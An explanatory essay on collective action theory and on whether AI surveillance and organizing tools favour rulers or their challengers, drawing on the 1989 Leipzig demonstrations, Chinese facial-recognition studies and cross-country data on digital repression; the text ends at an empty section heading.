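# Collective action and coordination costs for rulers and ruled under AI

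## Why people with a shared interest often fail to act together

Collective action is what people do together to get something that they all want and that none of them could easily get alone. Removing a government takes collective action, and so does keeping one in power, because a ruler's orders have no effect unless police officers, soldiers and officials carry them out together. Artificial intelligence could make acting together easier for both sides, and the question is which side would gain more. Rulers could use it for monitoring, prediction and automated organization, while their challengers could use it to organize and communicate more easily.

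"Rulers" here means those who hold state power, along with the insiders and agencies that act for them. "Challengers" are people who try to remove or constrain the rulers from outside, by protest, strike or uprising. Each side's coordination cost is what it takes to find allies, learn how many there are, agree on a plan, and trust that the others will carry it out. Social scientists studied these costs long before anyone asked about AI, mostly to explain why large populations can put up for decades with a government that most of them would like to see gone.

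### The free-rider problem

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that a group with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, even if all its members are rational and would gain if it did. Many economists and political scientists of the mid-twentieth century had assumed that such groups would act.

Olson, an economist, wrote mainly about trade unions, cartels and lobbies. His argument also applies to revolts because the people in them want a collective good, meaning a benefit that reaches everyone in the group once anyone has provided it, whether or not they helped. The end of a dictatorship is a collective good because even people who took no part in the revolt get free elections. Each person therefore does best by free riding, which means enjoying the benefit while leaving the effort and risk to others.

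A member who receives a fraction F of the group's gain from a good will pay for it alone if F × V is greater than C, where V is the good's value to the whole group and C is its cost.

Suppose five merchants would each gain 2,000 from the removal of a corrupt customs officer, and a lawsuit to remove him costs 1,500. Each merchant's fraction of the total gain is 0.20, and the ratio of cost to total gain, C/V, is 0.15, so any one of them could pay for the lawsuit alone and still gain 500. Now suppose a million citizens would each gain 2,000 from the fall of a government, and a campaign to bring it down costs 20 million. The group's gain is a hundred times the cost, a far better return than the lawsuit's. But each citizen's fraction is one in a million, well below the C/V of one in a hundred, so nobody will spend 20 million to gain 2,000.

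Splitting the cost among citizens does not help much. The campaign needs only 20 from each citizen. Suppose each 20 adds 2,000 to the group's expected gain. The person who gave it gets back a millionth of that gain, or 0.002, so a self-interested citizen keeps the 20.

The merchants are what Olson called a privileged group, in which at least one member gains enough to pay for the whole good alone. The good will probably be provided without any organization, though each merchant may hold out in the hope that another pays first. In an intermediate group, nobody gains that much, but the members are few enough to notice who is shirking, and the good may or may not be provided. A latent group is so large that one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference to anyone else. The million citizens are a latent group, and Olson concluded that such groups will not act unless their members have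 some reason to act other than the shared goal.

A selective incentive can get people with a shared interest to act together. It is a reward or penalty that reaches only those who take part, or only those who do not. Olson's standard example is the trade union. He thought that in most circumstances a union could not survive without some form of compulsory membership. Governments can use salaries, promotions and prison as selective incentives. Opposition movements usually have much less to offer and little power to punish.

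Olson credited David Hume with sensing the difference between small and large groups. Hume wrote in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows what the other is thinking and sees that the project will fail if he drops out. A thousand neighbours cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest, and even if all of them were willing, they would still have to work out who digs where. Olson counted this problem of organizing as a separate cost, made up of communication, bargaining, and setting up and staffing an organization. The total cost rises with the size of the group, though the cost per person need not, and much of it comes before the group has achieved anything. A group that already exists for another purpose has already met this cost.

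Cheap communication, through AI or anything else, attacks the second trouble. It leaves the fraction of one in a million exactly where it was.

Taken alone, the argument predicts less protest than there is. People do march, sometimes in enormous numbers. Olson accepted that altruists or irrational people might act for a group's sake, but he thought this rarely mattered in practice. He also conceded that his theory was not particularly useful for religious and philanthropic groups. Revolts often draw on such people. The meadow example also leaves out the fact that the risk of joining a protest depends on how many people have already joined.

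### Thresholds

Actions are strategic substitutes if other people's participation makes one's own less attractive, as when a neighbour has already paid for a shared drain, and strategic complements if it makes one's own more attractive. Rioting is to a large extent a strategic complement, because the police can easily arrest a single window-breaker, while each member of a crowd of five hundred runs a much smaller risk.

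*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must already be acting before the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs for that person. In a riot, instigators have a threshold of zero and will act alone. A respectable citizen with a job to lose may wait until 80 or 90 percent of the crowd has joined, and some people will never join.

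In a hypothetical crowd of a hundred people, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all hundred are rioting. This is a cascade, a chain in which each person who joins pushes more people past their thresholds.

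If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody else will join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The crowd's average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter remarked that a newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them, although the two crowds differ by only one person.

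In general, if r is the share of the crowd now rioting, the share rioting a moment later is F(r), the proportion of people whose threshold is r or lower (this F is unrelated to Olson's fraction). The crowd settles where F(r) = r. In the second square, it settles at one percent because of a gap in the distribution of thresholds that no opinion poll would detect.

This makes it hard to infer a population's mood from its behaviour. A ruler or a challenger would want to know about the few people with the lowest thresholds, who can matter more than the thousands in the middle. But the model takes thresholds as given without explaining where they come from, and its simple form assumes that everybody in the square can see how many have joined. In a dictatorship, people mostly cannot see that, and they have good reason to hide where they stand.

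### Why revolutions come as a surprise

Preference falsification means publicly expressing support one does not feel, because dissent is risky. Kuran (1989) used it in *Sparks and prairie fires* to explain why many revolutions come as a surprise but seem inevitable in hindsight.

In Kuran's model, a person chooses which side to support in public by weighing reputation and integrity. Supporters of a side reward each other and shun outsiders, and the rewards grow with the size of the side. But professing something one does not believe hurts, and it hurts more the further the public position is from the private one. The person does not consider the outcome of the struggle, because one person's influence on it is negligible. Kuran shared this premise with Olson and with Gordon Tullock's earlier account of joining a revolt.

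As the opposition's expected size grows, supporting the government does less for a person's reputation and supporting the opposition does more, so each person has some size at which they would switch sides. Those who privately detest the government switch early, and those who privately love it hold out longest, some even after it has fallen. These switching points are thresholds in Granovetter's sense, except that nobody can see anyone else's. Nearly everyone may therefore loathe the government while an observer sees a lone rioter and a public that seems content. A slight shock that moves a few people can then bring down the government.

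Kuran's evidence is that well-placed people failed to foresee revolutions shortly before they happened. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study described the country as an island of stability. Ayatollah Khomeini repeatedly predicted the Shah's fall in public, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that he expected the regime to suppress the unrest. As late as that December, his lieutenants were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. Lenin told a Swiss audience in early 1917 that older men like himself would not live to see Russia's revolution, and the tsar fell within weeks. The collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe, in the year Kuran's paper appeared, surprised its leaders and participants in much the same way.

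Once the fear has gone, people voice grievances they had kept to themselves, and historians find many causes in hindsight. Kuran also thought that new revolutionary governments turn so quickly to repression, even of people who risked their lives for the revolution, because their leaders remember how fast support for the last government collapsed.

The theory explains persuasively why revolutions surprise people, but it cannot predict which quiet country will have one, because private preferences and switching points are invisible beforehand. Kuran also chose his three cases (the third is France in 1789) because they had surprised people, so they don't show how many hated governments last. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?*, a later computer model of the theory, helps a little with this. With some refinements to Kuran's version, it reproduced the pattern of rare but sweeping cascades.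 It also treated how much each citizen knows about the state of everyone else as a variable, which Kuran had left implicit.

The angriest people do not always act first. Moderates began the Egyptian protests of 2011, and the Muslim Brotherhood, among Hosni Mubarak's fiercest critics, joined late. A person's threshold for joining depends on what they stand to lose as well as what they want, so it cannot be inferred from their opinions alone.

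### Leipzig, autumn 1989

The best-documented cascade of this kind took place in East Germany. Half a million people joined a revolt there in June 1953, and the regime crushed it. Lohmann (1997) recounts in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* that there were no more mass demonstrations until the autumn of 1989, when citizens of Leipzig marched on thirteen consecutive Mondays, from 25 September to 18 December.

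Most of the figures below come from the chronology on Leipzig's tourism site, leipzig.travel. The first figure comes from Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* (the SED was the ruling Socialist Unity Party). The lower figure for 16 October comes from European History Online's *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig, 1989*, and the lower figure for 6 November comes from Lohmann.

| Monday in 1989 | Estimated turnout | Circumstances |
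|---|---|---|
| 4 September | 1,200 | Gathering at St Nicholas Church |
| 25 September | 5,000 | First march on the city's ring road |
| 2 October | 20,000 | Violent police operation |
| 9 October | 70,000 (disputed) | Police stand by in force, then retreat |
| 16 October | 120,000 to 150,000 | State television news reports it briefly |
| 23 October | 300,000 | Party leader Erich Honecker has fallen five days earlier |
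| 30 October | 300,000 | Marchers come from all over the country |
| 6 November | 300,000 to 400,000 | Government resigns the next day; the Berlin Wall opens on 9 November |
| 18 December | 200,000 | Silent march with candles closes the year's series |

The Leipzig march of 25 September 1989 was partly an accident. Police lines blocked the roads to the market after the evening prayers, so the crowd went the other way, met people waiting in the side streets and ended up on the ring road. The police were obviously surprised and did not intervene, according to Runde Ecke Leipzig's *September 25, 1989*.

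Two weeks later, on 9 October, the authorities were ready. The local paper had printed a letter from a militia commander promising to stop the counter-revolution, with weapons if need be. *9 October in Leipzig* describes rumours that morning of tanks and an order to shoot, and an account in German History in Documents and Images' *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig* lists three thousand riot police, dog teams, tear gas and armoured trucks. The crowd came anyway and was too big to disperse, though its exact size is uncertain. In *Die Produktion historischer ›Tatsachen‹*, Karl-Dieter Opp, a German sociologist who has studied the protests for decades, calls the usual figure of 70,000 clearly wrong and blames careless handling of data. The weekly numbers are good enough to show that attendance rose steeply, but it would be unwise to draw more precise conclusions from them.

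Lohmann's *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994) interprets forty-two Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, East Germany, held in five cycles between 1989 and 1991, as a cascade of information. It argues that the marches made public some of the hidden information about how malign the regime was. The regime was no longer viable once people knew this, and the demonstrations slowly dwindled as they had less left to reveal. If this is right, the effect of a turnout depends on how it compares with what people expected. Five thousand marchers were startling in a country that had not had a mass demonstration for thirty-six years, but by December people learned nothing new from a turnout of two hundred thousand.

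The rise in turnout does not prove this account, because turnout would also have risen if people were safer in a larger crowd, as in Granovetter's square, or if they were dropping a pretence, as Kuran argues. The decline is stronger evidence, because safety in numbers does not explain why the marches shrank once the danger had passed. But people may also have stopped marching because they had got what they wanted.

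Olson's argument leaves unexplained why any individual joined the Leipzig protests. Opp, Peter Voss and Christiane Gern surveyed 1,300 Leipzigers at the end of 1990. A large percentage said they had believed their own participation made a difference, and the researchers concluded that protesters overrate their influence. Lohmann was unconvinced, because the respondents already knew the revolution had succeeded, which affects memory, and because the survey could not show that their belief had been mistaken.

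Lohmann made the second objection precise with a small game. Ten people live under a regime that falls if at least three of them revolt, and its fall is worth 1 to each of them. Each would suffer a private loss from taking part, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and joins if that loss is lower than the chance of being the decisive third rebel. Without any bias or altruism, the game has three equilibria, or patterns of behaviour in which nobody would want to change course given what the others do. In the first, nobody joins. In the second, each person joins with a probability of about 3.6 percent, and in the third with a probability of about 28 percent.

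With those probabilities, the regime falls less than 0.5 percent of the time in the middle case and about 57 percent of the time in the last. The people, their costs and their grievances are the same in every case, and only their expectations of one another differ. The game also shows that decisions to join can be both complements and substitutes within one revolt. Up to a point, other people's willingness to join raises the chance that one more rebel will tip the balance. Past that point, the revolt will probably succeed without the extra rebel, so people again have a reason to free ride.

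Each person in a group of ten can hope to be decisive, but in a crowd of 300,000 the chance is close to zero. Lohmann acknowledged that such large turnouts are the real challenge to the theory.

### Two things to coordinate

If expectations can decide whether a revolt happens, it matters which expectations a new technology changes. In *Communication Technology and Protest*, Little (2016) separates two problems. Political coordination is deciding whether to act without knowing how many others dislike the regime enough to join. Tactical coordination is choosing when, where and how to act without knowing what the others will choose.

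In Little's simplest model, a citizen who stays home gets zero and a citizen who protests gets

θ − k(t − v)²

where θ is the regime's unpopularity, t is the tactic the citizen picks (an hour, say, or a place), v is the average tactic of the other protesters, and k is how costly it is to be out of step with them. Turning up alone at the wrong square is expensive. The citizen does best to choose whatever she thinks the others will most likely choose, and her expected cost is then k divided by the precision of that guess. Doubling the precision halves the cost. Better information about logistics therefore makes protest more likely, and Little finds that this holds almost without exception.

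Information about grievances works differently, because it can either raise or lower the chance of protest. When criticism becomes easier to voice, people hear more of it, but they know why they are hearing more and discount it. Sometimes they also learn that the government is more popular than they had thought. In Little's model, better information about the regime's popularity raises the chance of protest on average if people's existing beliefs would keep them at home, and lowers it if those beliefs would lead them to protest. Little thinks this may be why studies of communication technology and dissent disagree so much, with some finding that it increases opposition and others that it reduces it. It would also explain the finding by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts that China's censors tolerate criticism of the regime but heavily censor calls for collective action.

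The result about logistics is seriously limited because the basic model assumes that the regime does nothing with the information protesters exchange. In practice, when ten thousand people receive a message about which square to go to, the police learn it too. Little notes that sceptics have argued that better communication technology helps regimes monitor and control their citizens more than it helps the citizens.

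Most components of a coordination cost fit Little's distinction between political and tactical coordination. Finding allies and learning how many there are is political, and agreeing on a plan is tactical. Trust is harder to classify, because someone who knows that the whole city is angry, and knows where and when to protest, may still doubt that others will come or wonder whether the friend who suggested it is an informer.

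The tactical problem was unusually easy to solve in Leipzig. St Nicholas had held peace prayers on Mondays since 1982, so everyone in the city knew when and where to go without leaflets. The congregation already existed for another purpose, and years earlier it had done the organizing work that Olson counts among the obstacles to collective action.

The marches also helped people coordinate politically because they took place in the open. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Anger that many people feel in private is not yet common knowledge, so each person may wait for the others to act. A crowd filling the ring road comes close to making that anger common knowledge, since everyone there sees the crowd and sees the others seeing it. Michael Chwe argues that public rituals serve the same purpose.

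### Rulers have to coordinate too

Hume thought government solved the meadow problem. Magistrates, he wrote, "need consult nobody but themselves" to form a plan. In Olson's terms, they are a small group with a large stake in the result, and they can also hand out selective incentives. This gives them an advantage over a million citizens, but only in forming the plan. The people who must carry it out are a large group with interests of their own.

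Some police and soldiers shirk. A policeman may look away, arrive late, or fire over people's heads, and pay and punishment correct this only if a superior can tell who did what. Their willingness to refuse an order also depends on how many others are refusing, because it is dangerous to refuse alone and much less so when the whole line is wavering. On 22 September 1989 East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, instructed the party's district leaders to nip the hostile actions in the bud. Seventeen days later, three of the party's district secretaries in Leipzig joined the conductor Kurt Masur and others in a public appeal for calm and dialogue, which local radio broadcast that afternoon, as Chronik der Wende's *The Fall of the Wall* records.

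Insiders may also plot against a ruler. Like outside challengers, they have to find out who else is ready to act without exposing themselves, but they do so within a smaller group and at greater risk. Egon Krenz, who replaced Honecker as party leader on 18 October, came from inside the leadership.

A government that punishes dissent teaches its subjects and its own officials to tell it what it wants to hear, so preference falsification misleads rulers as well as the ruled. In May 1989, Krenz announced that 98.85 percent of voters had backed the official candidates in East Germany's local elections. According to leipzig.travel, about a tenth had actually voted against them and about as many had refused to vote. By Kuran's account, Louis XVI thought the middle class was his strongest support just before the revolution it would lead. In June 1978, seven months before he fled, the Shah still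 believed that the demonstrators came from the fanatic fringes of Iranian society and would never appeal to the wider public.

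## The case that AI helps rulers more

Some scholars and activists think AI will increase the advantage that rulers already have. They argue that rulers can use a new tool at once because they are already organized. AI then lets rulers watch people with fewer staff and monitor their own police and officials more closely. Some also argue that automation will break up the workplaces where people used to organize against rulers.

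The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright made a large part of this case in *The Digital Dictators*, a 2020 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Social media had helped protesters bring down long-ruling dictators in Egypt, Libya, Tunisia and Yemen in the early 2010s, and many observers expected more to fall. The essay argued that dictators had instead learned to use the same technology against protest, which had become their main worry. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (2020), by the same three researchers, reports that coups ended about a third of the 198 dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, and protests ended 16 percent. Between 2001 and 2017, coups ended about 9 percent of those that fell, and protests ended 23 percent.

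The AI in the essay is mostly facial recognition and software that filters text and images. Today's language models can also read and summarize conversations in bulk, which if anything strengthens the argument.

### A tool for people who are already organized

Rulers may gain more from AI because they can adopt it more easily. A ministry needs only a decision and a budget to buy a tool and learn to use it. For an opposition movement, a shared AI system is itself a collective good, so Olson's free-rider problem applies to acquiring it. This could keep the least organized groups from benefiting most, even though they should have the most to gain from easier organizing.

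Eleven African governments had together spent more than $2 billion on AI-powered surveillance, according to a study by the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network cited in Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026). A government can import a system instead of developing one, and train a small group of officials to run it, often with Chinese help. By 2020 the Chinese firm Huawei had supplied surveillance technology to more than a dozen authoritarian regimes, according to Frantz and colleagues.

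Activists usually adapt to new technology later than rulers do. Cevallos (2025), in *How Autocrats Weaponize AI*, estimates that they often don't get the resources to counter a technology's misuse until a year or more after the technology becomes widely available. Cevallos works for CANVAS, an organization that supports nonviolent movements. When it surveyed activists and partners around the world, 97.1 percent said they wanted to learn more about using AI in their work.

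A year's delay is long enough for a government to arrest a movement's organizers. But the delay should be much shorter for general-purpose chatbots, which activists and police can often start using on the same day. Cevallos also thinks skill can make up for a good part of the gap in resources.

### Watching without watchers

Rulers could always watch people, but doing so took many watchers. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had almost 100,000 regular employees in 1989 and, by some accounts, between 500,000 and two million informants, in a country of about 16 million. Few dictators could maintain surveillance on that scale. Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright put the ratio of security personnel and informants to citizens at 1 to 40 in North Korea, but 1 to 5,090 in Saddam Hussein's Iraq and 1 to 10,000 in Chad under Hissène Habré.

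A regime that wants human watchers has to recruit them, train them and win their loyalty. Software may be expensive to buy, but once it is running, watching one more person costs very little. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) describes a contract signed in August 2018 by a municipal police department in the Chinese province of Heilongjiang. It called for a facial-recognition system covering at least 30 million people, nearly twice the population of East Germany. But a face match shows the police only where someone was, while an informant for the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, could also report what was said.

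Some evidence suggests that the software replaces people. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired significantly fewer officers a year after buying facial-recognition AI. A larger share of the new recruits went into desk jobs, and people still have to review what the system flags.

Cheaper surveillance can also make punishment more precise. A government that doesn't know who its opponents are may punish whole neighbourhoods, so staying at home doesn't keep people safe. If it can identify the people who took part, prison can work as a selective incentive to stay at home. Frantz and colleagues cite research by Gohdes on Syria, where the government's repression was more targeted when it could monitor the internet. *How authoritarianism transforms* summarizes work by Xu Xu that also links digital surveillance to more targeted repression and finds that this makes it cheaper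 for a dictator to buy support.

People may also become more careful as soon as they believe someone is watching, so a government could gain from surveillance before it arrests anybody. This chilling effect is among the main findings of Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology* (2026), which covers both democracies and dictatorships and includes spyware and tools for extracting data from phones as well as AI. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* is mostly sceptical of the ruler's advantage but accepts that AI may make repression cheaper, faster and more precise in the short run.

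### Checking the police and the officials

A ruler has to rely on agents whose interests differ from his own, which social scientists call a delegation problem. These agents may shirk, send only good news upwards, or collude with the people they are supposed to control.

Suppose a policeman can sell a dissident a warning about a raid for 100, but would lose a job worth 1,000 to him if his superiors found out. He will sell the warning unless he thinks they have more than a 10 percent chance of catching him. If they can check only one case in fifty, his expected loss is 20, so he sells it. If software compares every raid with officers' phone records and exposes one leak in five, his expected loss rises to 200, so he doesn't.

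China's leaders already use technology to monitor local officials. Censors often leave up complaints about local corruption on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and research that Frantz and colleagues cite suggests that leaders use these posts to judge how officials are performing. AI makes it practical to read millions of such complaints.

Automation may also let a ruler do without some agents. If an order to fire on a crowd needs fewer officers to carry it out, they are less likely to refuse together. But the same change could make it easier for a few insiders to use AI to seize power from the ruler.

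Rulers also lack honest information, as the Shah did in 1978. *Political survival in autocracies in the AI era*, by Félix, Duarte and colleagues, builds a theory around this problem. They argue that most economic theories of autocracy describe an equilibrium and so leave out what the dictator, his supporters and his opponents do not know. They combine earlier work on the dictator's ignorance with Tullock's work on why people don't join revolts to study how AI might prevent an overthrow or a transition to democracy.

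In Kuran's model, nobody can see anyone else's switching point. If a ruler could estimate those points from people's messages, purchases and movements, he would know how close the country was to revolt, but his subjects would not. He might then forecast protests or make concessions to the few people most likely to start one.

But this works only if the data are accurate, and people who fear the police have good reason to be careful about what they type. Rulers also still have a delegation problem, because officials have to install the cameras and enter the records, and an official who used to falsify reports can falsify the data instead.

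### Losing the workplace

The staff of a factory or office, like the congregation at St Nicholas, have already done much of the work of organizing. Workers know one another, can see who joins a strike, and often have a union that can call one. Garment workers joined the Cambodian protests that followed the fraudulent election of July 2013. Chenoweth (2020) notes in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* that labour unions, professional associations and other organizations stopped cooperating with the regime during Sudan's 2019 revolution.

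If AI lets a factory run with a tenth of its staff, the workers it lays off lose a network they could have used to organize, while the interior ministry keeps its own. This forecast is less certain than the claims about surveillance, because those workers would also have more time and more to be angry about, and they may find somewhere else to organize.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

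The most careful test of whether AI helps rulers prevent protest is *AI-tocracy*, by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports around the world. The episodes included protests, public demands and threats such as calls for a boycott. They also searched 2,997,105 government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 firms that produce facial-recognition AI. Police and other public security agencies had signed 28,023 of the matching contracts.

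Unrest in a prefecture (an administrative unit below the province) led the police to buy more AI and more high-resolution cameras. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how far values typically lie from the average, police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

It was harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Because police buy AI where they expect trouble, a simple comparison could make it look as though AI causes unrest. Beraja and colleagues got round this by using the weather, which the police don't control. A statistical procedure chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures, combinations of them, and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. Thunder on a day of unrest elsewhere was among the strongest, although weather alone predicted little. The researchers then asked whether these conditions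 produced less unrest where the police had already accumulated more AI. In simplified form, they estimated

unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (AI × weather) + other factors

where "AI" is the stock the police had built up by the previous quarter and "weather" is the amount of unrest that the conditions predict. The important number is c, which shows how far AI changes the effect of the weather. In the basic version b is 0.92 and c is −0.23. Where the police have an average stock of AI, a one-standard-deviation rise in predicted unrest therefore goes with a rise of 0.92 standard deviations in actual unrest. Where their stock is one standard deviation above average, the rise is only 0.69, or a quarter less. A similar increase in AI and cameras together cut the effect by at least half, but cameras alone did not reliably reduce it.

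This means that AI weakened the response to conditions that favour unrest, not that it cut unrest by a quarter. In average weather, prefectures with more police AI had almost the same amount of unrest as the rest, although that comparison has the problem that using weather was meant to solve. The basic estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, though it meets the usual, stricter 5 percent standard once the calculation allows for differences in population.

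Several checks support the result. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no significant effect, so the result probably doesn't come from better-run local governments buying more technology of every kind. Past unrest did not weaken the response to weather, and the estimate barely changed when the researchers accounted for police hiring.

The study also found that police contracts in areas with unrest helped firms develop more AI. Firms that won their first police contract in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter had produced about ten more software products within two years, an increase of 48.6 percent. Around half of the extra products were for commercial customers. These firms were also about three times as likely to begin exporting as firms whose first contracts, in similarly restless places, came from other public bodies. The study found no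 sign that rival firms lost out. Unrest thus leads the police to buy AI, and their purchases help firms develop more of it, while protesters have no comparable source of income for their own tools. Other governments may also be able to buy the resulting products.

These findings may not hold more generally. The study covers one country, with an unusually capable state and a large AI industry. Facial recognition is most useful against people who appear in public, so the results provide little evidence about software that reads private messages. Most of the unrest was local, and putting down a local dispute is very different from surviving a revolution. The data end in 2020, before the spread of today's language models.

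Relying on news reports is another risk, because a local government that buys surveillance tools may also be good at keeping protests out of the news. The authors reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. This makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out. The authors also say they are not claiming that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. They did not measure what protesters gained from technology over the same years, so their results cannot show which side gained more.

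### Dictatorships compared

Cross-country evidence is broader but much less precise. Frantz and colleagues built an index of digital repression from six measures: monitoring, censoring and shutting down social media, filtering and shutting down the internet, and promoting state-controlled social networks. They then followed dictatorships from 2001 to 2017 to see what happened when each became more repressive online.

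A one-point rise in the index, slightly more than a standard deviation, lowered the chance of any protest in the following year by 4 to 6 percentage points, against an average of 58 percent. Over the period, the effect on whether any protest happened weakened, but the effect on the number of protests grew. Governments that repressed more online also used more torture and political killing, which suggests that digital tools help the police find people to hurt and do not replace older methods.

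The evidence that digital repression helps dictatorships survive is weaker than the evidence that it reduces protests. The average risk of a dictatorship falling was 3.7 percent a year. The risk was one or two percentage points lower for dictatorships with more digital repression, but this result depended on the statistical method. When a dictatorship increased its digital repression, its risk of falling hardly changed.

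None of the six measures isolates AI. A government can shut down the internet without AI, by phoning the telecom companies. The data also stop in 2017. The scores combine experts' judgements, using a method explained in the Digital Society Project's *DSP Codebook v8* (2026). An expert who has just watched a protest movement fail may rate the government as more repressive, and Frantz and colleagues used the previous year's scores partly to avoid this problem. Governments also don't always use the technology they have. Daminov, who compared 83 non-democratic regimes, notes that some technologically advanced autocracies seldom use covert repression, while some less advanced ones use it far more.

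Mass movements against rulers seem to be succeeding less often. Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, counts a campaign as successful if it overthrows a government or wins independence within a year of its peak. By that standard, 65 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34 percent did between 2010 and 2019, even though people started a record 96 campaigns in that period. On the website of the Ash Center's Nonviolent Action Lab, Chenoweth now says authoritarianism is winning, particularly against pro-democracy movements.

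These figures cannot show that AI is responsible. Success rates began to fall around 2010, before most police forces had much AI to use, and armed rebellions have been failing more often since the 1970s. Chenoweth mostly blames the movements themselves, which rely too heavily on street demonstrations and have become smaller. Average peak participation fell from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent after 2010. Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalysed the underlying data in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* and found no clear basis for the claim that nonviolent campaigns succeed substantially more often than violent ones. Their objection is to the comparison between methods and does not explain the fall in success rates.

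If surveillance keeps crowds small, weak movements and strong states may not be separate explanations, which would support the view that AI favours rulers. Surveillance may have this effect as police forces acquire more AI, but crowds were already shrinking in the 2000s, and a count of campaigns doesn't show whether people stayed at home out of fear or because nobody had organized them.

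## The case that AI helps challengers more

The opposite view also starts from the fact that rulers are already organized. Governments could always pay for translators, lawyers, analysts and full-time organizers, so AI that does this work cheaply mostly saves them money. Students or garment workers who never had such help can use AI to do things they could not do before.

Suppose a strike committee needs to reach workers who speak four languages, and each translation of a leaflet costs 200. The committee has no budget, so it prints its leaflets in one language. The interior ministry wants to warn the same workers against striking, and it can easily afford all three translations. If AI cuts the price of translation to almost nothing, the ministry saves nearly 600 a leaflet, while the committee can write to three groups of workers it could not reach before.

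The argument assumes diminishing returns, so that a ministry's thousandth analyst adds less than an opposition committee's first. This is plausible for translation, drafting and legal advice, but less so for surveillance, where each new source of data can make the others more useful.

Access to AI may also be fairly equal. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier notes that a billionaire's phone today is no better than anyone else's and expects AI agents to become similarly cheap. A group can already run some models on its own computers, where a government cannot easily switch them off.

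### Bargaining by the thousand

Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. It builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people could settle many conflicts through private deals if bargaining were easy. It is usually hard because people have to find everyone affected, negotiate with them and enforce the result. Economists call these burdens transaction costs, and they overlap heavily with what Olson called the costs of organizing.

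Krier imagines a future in which everyone has an AI agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them. When a factory proposes to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition almost instantly and name one price for accepting the pollution. A resident might hold out for an absurd sum. For a similar case, in which homeowners negotiate with a developer, Krier suggests that each homeowner privately enter the lowest payment they would accept and that software turn these into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Everyone receives the same price if the deal goes through, so exaggerating gains a homeowner nothing and may prevent the deal.

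Krier writes that the residents' agents solve the collective action problem instantly, but those residents have an easier problem than Olson's million citizens. The factory can pay each resident for agreeing, which is a selective incentive. When a dictatorship ends, citizens who didn't march benefit too, so that benefit can't work as a selective incentive.

A government is also harder to bargain with than a factory. Krier accepts that the state has to enforce the agents' deals and that rulers cannot bind themselves, since no higher authority can hold them to a promise. Public records and automated audits might make broken promises more embarrassing for rulers, but a dictator can control the auditors too. Krier also wants every agent to obey the law, so where calling a strike is a crime, an agent would have to refuse to help with one. The essay makes a good case that AI could let large groups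 form coalitions easily, but its case that rulers would have to listen to them is much weaker.

### What a scattered group could do

Some of these uses need no new institutions. An AI system could introduce people who would otherwise never meet, such as nurses in two distant towns who have the same complaint about the same minister. In *The Algorithmic Hand*, Peixoto (2025) imagines systems that detect when groups with little in common want the same thing, as food-justice campaigners and opponents of waste might on farm subsidies. But to make such matches, a system would need information about what people privately want, which the secret police would also want.

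Once people have found each other, they have to agree on what to do. If 3,000 people each speak for two minutes, the meeting lasts 100 hours. An AI system could interview all of them at once, sort out where they agree and disagree, draft a proposal, and revise it until most of them can accept it. The Habermas Machine, an experimental system from 2024, already does a version of this with small groups. *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, 2025) reports that activists, social scientists and technologists who met at Harvard in December 2024 thought chatbots might also mediate disputes within movements. The participants worried, however, that groups might skip the messy arguments through which members come to share a purpose.

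AI could take over much of the logistics. The Harvard participants suggested using it to follow police movements during a protest and plan escape routes. *AI for Democracy Movements*, a 2026 report by Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian on a second workshop, describes chatbots that adapt a call to action to each person and later check whether the person followed through. Organizers who had used such chatbots were surprised that many people responded well even when they knew they were talking to a chatbot. The organizers suspected that people liked getting an answer, which they don't get from a mass email.

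A movement could also use a model to test its plans by asking how the government might respond, or to teach new members about past campaigns. But Chenoweth and colleagues warn that models invent facts, flatter their users and miss local circumstances, and bad advice about a protest can get someone killed. Models also work less well in less common languages, which a scattered opposition may need most.

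Political appeals may become less effective as AI multiplies them. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and making contracts in digital markets, but also to cause congestion. The same could happen in politics. If forty groups can each send every citizen a personal appeal every morning, most citizens will stop reading them.

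### Pledges that depend on other people

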